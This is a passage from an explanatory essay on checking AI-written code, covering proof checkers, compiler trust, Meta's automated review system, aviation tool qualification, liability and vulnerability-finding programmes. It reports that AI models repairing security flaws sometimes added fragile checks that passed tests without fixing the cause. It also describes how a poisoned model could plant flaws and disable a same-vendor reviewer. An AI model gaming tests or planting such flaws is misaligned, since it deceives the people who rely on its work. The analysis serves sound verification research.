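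Human-written proofs about checkers can also be wrong. Carneiro published a proof about Lean's logic and later found an error in one of its technical steps. Two results became conjectures again, but the main conclusion, that the logic is consistent, still follows from a different argument. Carneiro's long-running attempt to verify lean4lean has exposed one fault that could have let a false proof through.

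Con-leche's proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent, meaning that it contains no contradiction. No proof in Lean could establish Lean's own consistency without some such assumption. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a program can check its proofs. Any such system has a sentence *G* about numbers that is true exactly when the system has no proof of *G*. If the system proved *G*, it could also prove that this proof exists, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. That would amount to proving that *G* is false. A consistent system therefore has no proof of *G*, and so *G* is true. This argument is simple enough to write out inside the system, which gives a proof of "if the system is consistent, then *G*". If the system also proved its own consistency, the two proofs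 together would prove *G*, which a consistent system can't do.

Mathematicians accept set theory mainly because generations of use have turned up no contradiction. Lean's logic relies on slightly stronger assumptions than ZFC, the usual version of set theory. Bresolin and Mamino explain in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinities too large for ZFC to prove they exist.

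They also warn that a consistent system can prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, it remains so with the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" added. Bresolin and Mamino rule out this kind of problem for a large class of statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers by showing that Lean's logic proves such a statement if and only if the extended set theory does.

Consistency alone is enough for the calculator. If it gave a wrong answer for some range of dates, a finite calculation would show the mistake, and Lean could prove the answer wrong. That proof would contradict any proof that every answer is right.

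### Compilers and hardware

A proof about con-leche covers its source code, but a computer runs the machine code compiled from it. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe con-leche as unable to accept a false proof, relative to set theory, but De Moura points out that bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still cause a wrong verdict.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that the security company found with the help of GPT-5.6. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. According to its definition in Lean's logic, the function should return an empty text when given an astronomically high position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and treats the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits combined the two answers to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty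 one, then used that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The kernel was not at fault, and the trick was visible in the list of axioms, which included an extra one from `native_decide`. The bug was present in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used for the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's main theorem depended only on the three standard axioms, so its proof can't have used this trick.

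To protect con-leche from compiler faults, Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, then proved with a verification tool called Aeneas that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs go through different compilers, which are unlikely to have exactly the same bug. If both programs accept a proof, a compiler fault is therefore much less likely to be the reason.

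Compilers can also hide deliberate changes. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such an attack in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". An attacker changes a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. The attacker then adds a second change, so that the compiler recognises its own source code and inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. After compiling this altered compiler once, the attacker deletes both changes from the source. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong, but every new version built with the altered compiler will carry the attack forward. The same method could make a proof checker accept one particular false theorem. In a 2023 discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one participant asked whether anybody wanted to try Thompson's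 idea on Lean.

David A. Wheeler's method for detecting such an attack, diverse double-compiling, needs a second compiler of unrelated origin. The tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting program has different machine code from the suspect because a different compiler made it, but it should behave as the source code prescribes. The tester then uses this program to compile the same source code and compares the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect produces when it compiles that code. If the source code is clean and both compilers work correctly and predictably, the two files should be identical. An attack hidden only in the suspect would make them differ. A match rules out Thompson's attack unless the second compiler contains the same hidden changes, but it doesn't show that the source code is free of faults.

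The chain of checking ends at the hardware. A stray error in one computer's memory could turn a rejection into an acceptance, but this is very unlikely to happen on dozens of machines that all produced the same export. A design flaw is harder to rule out by repeating the check. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, and every affected chip made the same mistakes. Running the check on processors of different designs helps in the same way as using different compilers.

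The chain of checking ends in a few public components that change slowly and that many people have reasons to attack and repair. These components could still have faults, but they are a better place to stop than a grader whose labels a few people have checked on 60 comments. For a proof of a statement like the Riemann hypothesis, the remaining risk from the checkers, compilers and hardware is very small.

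### Ordinary software seldom has a vetted theorem

Alpöge could not choose what to prove, because Mathlib already contained the statement and mathematicians had agreed on its meaning long before any AI tried to prove it. By contrast, an AI that proves a business program correct usually must first translate someone's request into logic, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the resulting theorem even if the theorem misstates the request.

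Even in mathematics, stating the theorem can be the hard part. Xena describes a version of the Hodge conjecture whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

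According to Xena, the best evidence that this classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. The same protection applies to the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Software usually lacks this protection, because the AI author can change the program to fit the theorem.

A checked proof may also cover less than people assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Customers who are told that a program has a machine-checked proof should likewise ask which theorem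 the machine checked.

The design carries over best when one statement applies to many programs. "No input makes this program read or write outside its memory" means much the same for a video player as for a compression library, so experts can vet it once, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries, described earlier, are largely of this kind. Published standards for file formats and encryption are another source of shared statements, although someone must still translate them into logic. Once the statement is settled, checking is fast enough to repeat after every change to the code, since con-leche took only minutes to check even the 17-million-line proof.

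Some developers are bringing the design to everyday programming. In *TScert*, cristianoc presents a checker for TypeScript, a language used in many web applications. The checker accepts a function only if it comes with a proof, and the checker itself has a soundness proof in Lean. A programmer would still have to state what the function should do.

Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) suggests how much of an ordinary application is likely to have such a statement. RealWorld is a standard exercise for web developers, a small publishing site with user accounts and articles. The author wrote all of it in Lean and proved a few properties, which Lean rechecks at every build, but defined success for the application as a whole as passing RealWorld's two official test suites, one for the server's responses and one for the website.

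## Who acts as the third party and what its verdict may decide

A proof checker's verdict can settle whether a proof is valid, because anyone who doubts it can run a second checker. An AI reviewer's verdict on ordinary software is weaker evidence. How much a company should let it decide depends on how much harm a missed fault could do, whether that harm is reversible, and who controls the reviewer.

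### Advice, routing and approval

A company can treat the verdict as advice and still have a person read every change. It can use the verdict for routing, so that people read only the changes that look risky. Or it can merge whatever the reviewer passes without having a person read it.

Suppose an AI author submits 10,000 changes that contain 1,000 faults. The AI reviewer examines every change and misses 30% of the faults. A careful person misses half, and whether the person misses a fault doesn't depend on whether the AI missed it. Suppose also that the riskiest fifth of the changes contains 600 of the faults, and a company using routing sends exactly that fifth to people.

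| Use of the verdict | Changes a person reads | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 10,000 | 150 |
| Routing | 2,000 | 210 |
| Approval without a person | 0 | 300 |

Routing saves 80% of the reading here and lets through 60 more faults than advice. But if people skim a change after seeing a clean report, and so miss 80% of the faults instead of half, advice lets through 240 faults. Routing with careful readers would then let through fewer faults than advice and still require less reading. If people and the AI reviewer tend to miss the same faults, human readers catch fewer of the faults the AI missed in either case.

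Routing also means approving some changes without a person, since nobody reads the other 8,000. The calculator's Saturday fault could easily be among them, because changing a 5 to a 6 is a very small edit.

### Meta's RADAR

Meta uses both routing and approval at a large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. They all work at Meta, which built the system and supplied the data.

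Meta built RADAR because people could no longer keep up with code review. Over one year, the amount of code in each change that a person merged grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month grew by 51%. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Together, the two increases suggest about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

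RADAR first sorts each change by where it came from. It then applies a limit based on the Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident (a failure in the live service). Under a P20 limit, only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify.

| Source of the change | Main conditions | Usual risk limit |
|---|---|---|
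| A fixed script without AI | People have vetted the script | None, and no AI review of each change |
| A bulk edit that uses AI | People have vetted its configuration | P20 |
| A standard task for RACER, Meta's AI coding agent | 60 days without an incident, few reversals or human rejections, a daily cap | P50 for trusted tasks, P20 for others |
| A person | A suitable role and a place on an on-call rota | P5 |

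An AI-written change then has to pass three layers of checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), and any change that needs additional reviews.
2. The risk score has to be within the limit.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as formatting, added tests or the removal of unused code. It also looks for warning signs, such as logic errors, security flaws or large structural changes. It approves only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

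A change that fails any check goes to a person. If a change passes every check, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

When a change by a human author passes the checks, the author can merge it at once and a colleague will review it afterwards. If the change also meets a stricter set of criteria, it needs no human review. The author can always wait for a human review before merging.

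Adams and colleagues don't report how often the AI reviewer's verdicts are right at a confidence of 8, so that score can't be read as an 80% chance of being right. The required track record is easier to interpret. If a RACER task has merged 300 changes without an incident, the formula for clean tests gives an upper limit of 1% on its incident rate, at 95% confidence. If a task merged 2,000 changes a day, the highest cap, for all 60 days without an incident, the limit would be about 1 in 40,000, provided that future changes resemble past ones.

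RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 (62%). It has handled as many as 25,000 in a day. The median review time, including waiting, was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. After Meta relaxed a risk limit from P25 to P50, the approval rate reached 60.31%. The paper gives no earlier rate, so the effect of the new limit is unclear.

### Why one-fiftieth doesn't measure the reviewer

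At Meta, RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth of the production incident rate. Meta had selected these changes as low-risk, so their rates would be lower even if the AI reviewer contributed nothing.

The risk score alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (0.6/0.1) and the others at 0.44 times the average (0.4/0.9), a ratio of 13.5 to 1 before an AI reviewer has read any code. RADAR's exclusion rules and track-record requirements probably widen the gap.

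Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They add in a footnote that experts examined every incident and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that human review would not have prevented any of them. This judgment is more relevant to the reviewer's skill, but the experts already knew the outcome in each case and worked for the company that built the system.

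Meta could measure the AI reviewer's contribution by auditing a random sample of the changes it approved. The existing figures show only that Meta can merge many routine changes without a human reader and see few incidents, as long as the whole selection process stays in place. A company that copied only the AI reviewer and the confidence limit would have no reason to expect the same result.

### NASA's reviewers report to people

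NASA decides which projects must have independent verification and validation based on how serious a failure would be. *SWE-141*, a requirement in its software engineering handbook, covers human spaceflight projects, projects costing more than $1 billion, and those with significant radioactive material. It also covers some cheaper missions if their payload is important enough, and senior managers can add others. If NASA lacks the money to review a qualifying project, the project must pay for the review itself or obtain a formal waiver.

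The reviewing organisation needs technical, managerial and financial independence, and it can't be part of a company associated with the developer. Even a perceived conflict of interest rules it out. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation facility does the work unless the agency approves another reviewer. Review starts by the time the project settles its requirements, when mistakes are still cheap to correct.

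NASA's most independent reviewers still only advise the project team and other stakeholders, who use their conclusions to make decisions. RADAR can merge code, even though it has no independence from Meta. This difference makes sense because Meta can undo a mistake more easily than NASA can. Meta releases changes in stages, watches for problems and can quickly reverse a bad change, whereas NASA may lose a spacecraft that fires its engine at the wrong moment.

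NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends against safety-critical uses of AI unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case (an argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable). It encourages assurance staff to use AI tools to find defects, but the staff must validate the results.

### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

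Aviation standards specify in more detail what a tool's verdict may replace. DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools that developers use. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts both as a way to show compliance with its rules. Developers must qualify certain tools before relying on them, by producing evidence that each tool is dependable enough for its job.

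The amount of evidence depends on two things. One is the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. The other is what the tool could do wrong. Qualification level 1 is the strictest and level 5 the least strict:

| What the tool could do wrong | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
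| Miss an error, when its result also justifies dropping other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the middle row. DO-178C requires several rounds of checking. If a developer uses a tool's result to skip another round, the tool has to be good enough to catch the errors that round would have caught. Unlike level 5, level 4 therefore requires a description of everything the tool does and a check that it does so.

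According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, qualifying a tool should give at least as much confidence as the process the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. An AI reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to meet this standard, but the developer needs evidence about the particular process the reviewer would replace.

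An AI reviewer could fall in any of the three rows, depending on how people use it:

- If it comments on the code and people still carry out every required check, it needs no qualification. A topic paper by FAS, an industry forum on aviation software, says this of any tool that developers don't use to show compliance.
- If its verdict replaces a person's check that the code follows a coding standard, it belongs in the bottom row.
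- If a clean verdict also lets the developer skip some tests, it moves to the middle row.
- If it rewrites the code, it belongs in the top row, because it can now insert errors. For level A software, qualification would jump from level 4 or 5 to level 1.

A reviewer that changes `>= 6` to `>= 5` becomes a second author of the code. The developer can avoid the extra qualification by having someone verify the new code independently of the tool, since the AI reviewer's approval of its own repair would not be enough.

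This suspicion of rewriting is justified. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 working drafts while reviewing them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested repairs to known security flaws at the software company 1Password. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws under various conditions, and counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and left the program's other behaviour intact.

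Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the cause, and sometimes they changed what the program did. Results from six deliberately difficult flaws can't establish a failure rate for ordinary repairs, but they show that an incomplete patch can look finished.

Two further requirements would be awkward for AI reviewers. A second topic paper by FAS says that developers should document how they ensure that a tool is deterministic. An AI reviewer can give different findings each time it reads the same code, as happened in the repeated runs in *PROBE*. A third paper by FAS adds that at levels 1 to 4, tools used to build or check the qualified tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. An AI grader that measured the reviewer's recall could therefore need its own qualification.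 A proof checker suits these rules much better because it does the same thing each time and people can inspect it.

### Guidance on AI tools in 2026

Regulators and standards bodies are only beginning to address tools of this kind. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, asked at a June workshop whether an AI tool could qualify without human involvement. It concluded in its slides that a person has to stay involved until the qualification standard changes. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists standards in preparation, including ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard on AI that was due at the end of 2026, and ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

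Some developers have started to fit AI reviewers into the existing rules. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe one that NVIDIA designed to check written requirements for its DriveOS car software. They classified it under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars. Under their rule, the AI grades the requirements but cannot edit them, and a person makes the decision. They tune it for high recall because they consider an unnecessary alert less harmful than a missed defect.

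Di Miscio and Saracino expect the tool to need only the lowest of the standard's three levels of confidence. They accept that it could mask an error, but argue that the surrounding process would very probably catch it. The tool's findings may help show that the requirements are adequate, but must not be the only evidence.

This argument is in some tension with the same slides' calculation that the requirements and related documents create tens of millions of pairs to compare, which would take tens of thousands of working days by hand. If people can't do the whole comparison, they may not catch what the tool misses. The low classification also depends on keeping the other checks. A company that later dropped them to save time would have to classify the tool again.

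In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten, the agency's definition covers a device if generative AI is integral to its output or functionality. A heart monitor whose conventional software was written by an AI would fall outside it. Companies are not waiting for specific rules, judging by the consultancy Innolitics' guide, *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026).

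### One vendor for both author and reviewer

De Moura argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that the company supplying the AI author should not also supply the verification. The verifier is the last defence against a bad program, and a vendor that sells both has a conflict of interest because a reviewer that often found serious faults would be bad publicity for its AI author. De Moura wants the verification platform to be open source, with no single vendor in control.

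Security is another reason to buy the reviewer from a different supplier. De Moura warns that an attacker who poisons a model's training data or takes over the service that runs it could plant subtle flaws in everything the model writes. If the reviewer depends on the same model or service, the attacker may be able to disable the review too. A separate supplier makes this harder, even if the second model catches no more accidental mistakes.

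The conflict of interest matters most when outsiders can't repeat the check. If a vendor supplies a program with a formal proof, customers can run the proof through several independent checkers, and the vendor's motives hardly matter once the customers have agreed on the theorem. Customers can't verify an AI reviewer's clean report this way. They can ask another reviewer, but if it also finds nothing, both may have missed the same fault.

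In-house review still has strong practical advantages. Meta's reviewer has access to private code and incident records, and RADAR can stop treating a kind of task as trusted as soon as changes of that kind cause trouble. An outside firm would need the same information and would have to handle up to 25,000 changes a day. Context also matters for accuracy, since most of the private-code faults Yang, He and colleagues studied were not visible in the changed lines.

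In-house reviewers also have a reason to be careful when a mistake costs their own company money, as when a bad change takes Meta's service offline. The incentive is weaker when customers or strangers bear most of the harm, as with a medical device or a program that calculates legal deadlines. A third party is worth more in those cases, even if it is slower.

RADAR shows how independence can weaken inside a company. Each part of Meta can set its own risk limits, and one relaxed its limit for automated changes so far that it effectively bypassed the risk score and relied on the AI reviewer. The decision may have been sensible, but under NASA's rules the people whose work is under review could not make it.

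A company could keep the daily review in-house and let an outsider control how that reviewer is checked. The outsider would plant faults without warning, audit a random sample of approved changes and see the incident records. This would need far less capacity than reviewing every change, and the company could not quietly choose which results to count. However, the third party would only be measuring an in-house reviewer, and faults in approved changes outside the sample would still get through.

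### Who answers for a wrong approval

Suppose an AI reviewer approves the calculator with the Saturday fault, and an office misses a legal deadline as a result. The AI reviewer can't pay compensation or lose a licence. The loss has to fall on the office, the company that sold the calculator, or the vendor of the AI author or reviewer.

Aviation assigns responsibility for checks before anything goes wrong. The FAA's circular makes applicants for certification responsible for carrying out the planned checks and producing the evidence. Under DO-330, a tool's developer can supply much of the evidence, but the tool's user has to state what the tool is for and justify relying on it. The FAA says in its roadmap for AI safety to treat AI as a tool, not a human, and to assign responsibility clearly. An applicant therefore couldn't defend a faulty program by saying the AI had approved it.

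Outside such regimes, the answer depends on the harm and on local law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that injures someone even if the manufacturer was not careless, so an AI reviewer's approval would not by itself be an excuse. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of the missed deadline. For those, the office would probably have to rely on its contract with the seller, and the seller on its contract with the reviewer's vendor. That second contract may limit what the vendor has to pay.

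Each of the three uses of a verdict also makes different people in a company responsible for it. When the verdict is advice, an engineer approves the change and can explain why. When approval is automatic, nobody decides on that particular change, so responsibility lies with whoever set the required confidence at 8, chose the risk limit or allowed that kind of task into the system. A company that wants to trace a wrong approval should record who made those choices, which version of the reviewer ran, and what specification it received.

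Requiring a human engineer to sign off on every change doesn't solve this if the engineer has no time to read the code. The engineer would then take the blame for a decision the AI reviewer had effectively made.

### More findings than people can fix

Even a correct verdict has no effect until someone acts on it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and lists its findings in a public ledger. Anthropic is close to a third party for much of this software because it neither wrote the code nor works for the volunteers and companies who maintain it, though it has an interest in showing what its models can do.

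The security company VulnCheck counted the ledger's entries in November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that only 217 of the thousands of reported flaws had been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

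The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of the ledger's 37,966 findings. That percentage makes the record look worse than it is, because the total includes duplicates, withdrawn findings and many candidates still awaiting human review. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism only partly justified. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

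Much of the delay comes before anyone reports a flaw. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidate flaws at over 29,000 after six months. People had reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take nearly two years to review, even if the models found nothing new.

Skipping this step leaves the work to the maintainers. Anthropic's new service sends findings to projects that ask for them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, though some of the 19 may still have described ordinary bugs. VulnCheck also recounts an earlier case in which five reported flaws in curl turned out to be three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability. Anthropic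 claims 94.2% accuracy across the ledger, but VulnCheck questions this figure because it is unclear how duplicates and withdrawn findings are counted.

A fix takes time to reach users as well. On Anthropic's dashboard, a flaw counts as patched once the maintainers have released a repair, even if few people have installed it. Letting AI write the repairs would shorten the queue, but the results of Mierczuk and colleagues give maintainers good reason to review each patch before merging it.
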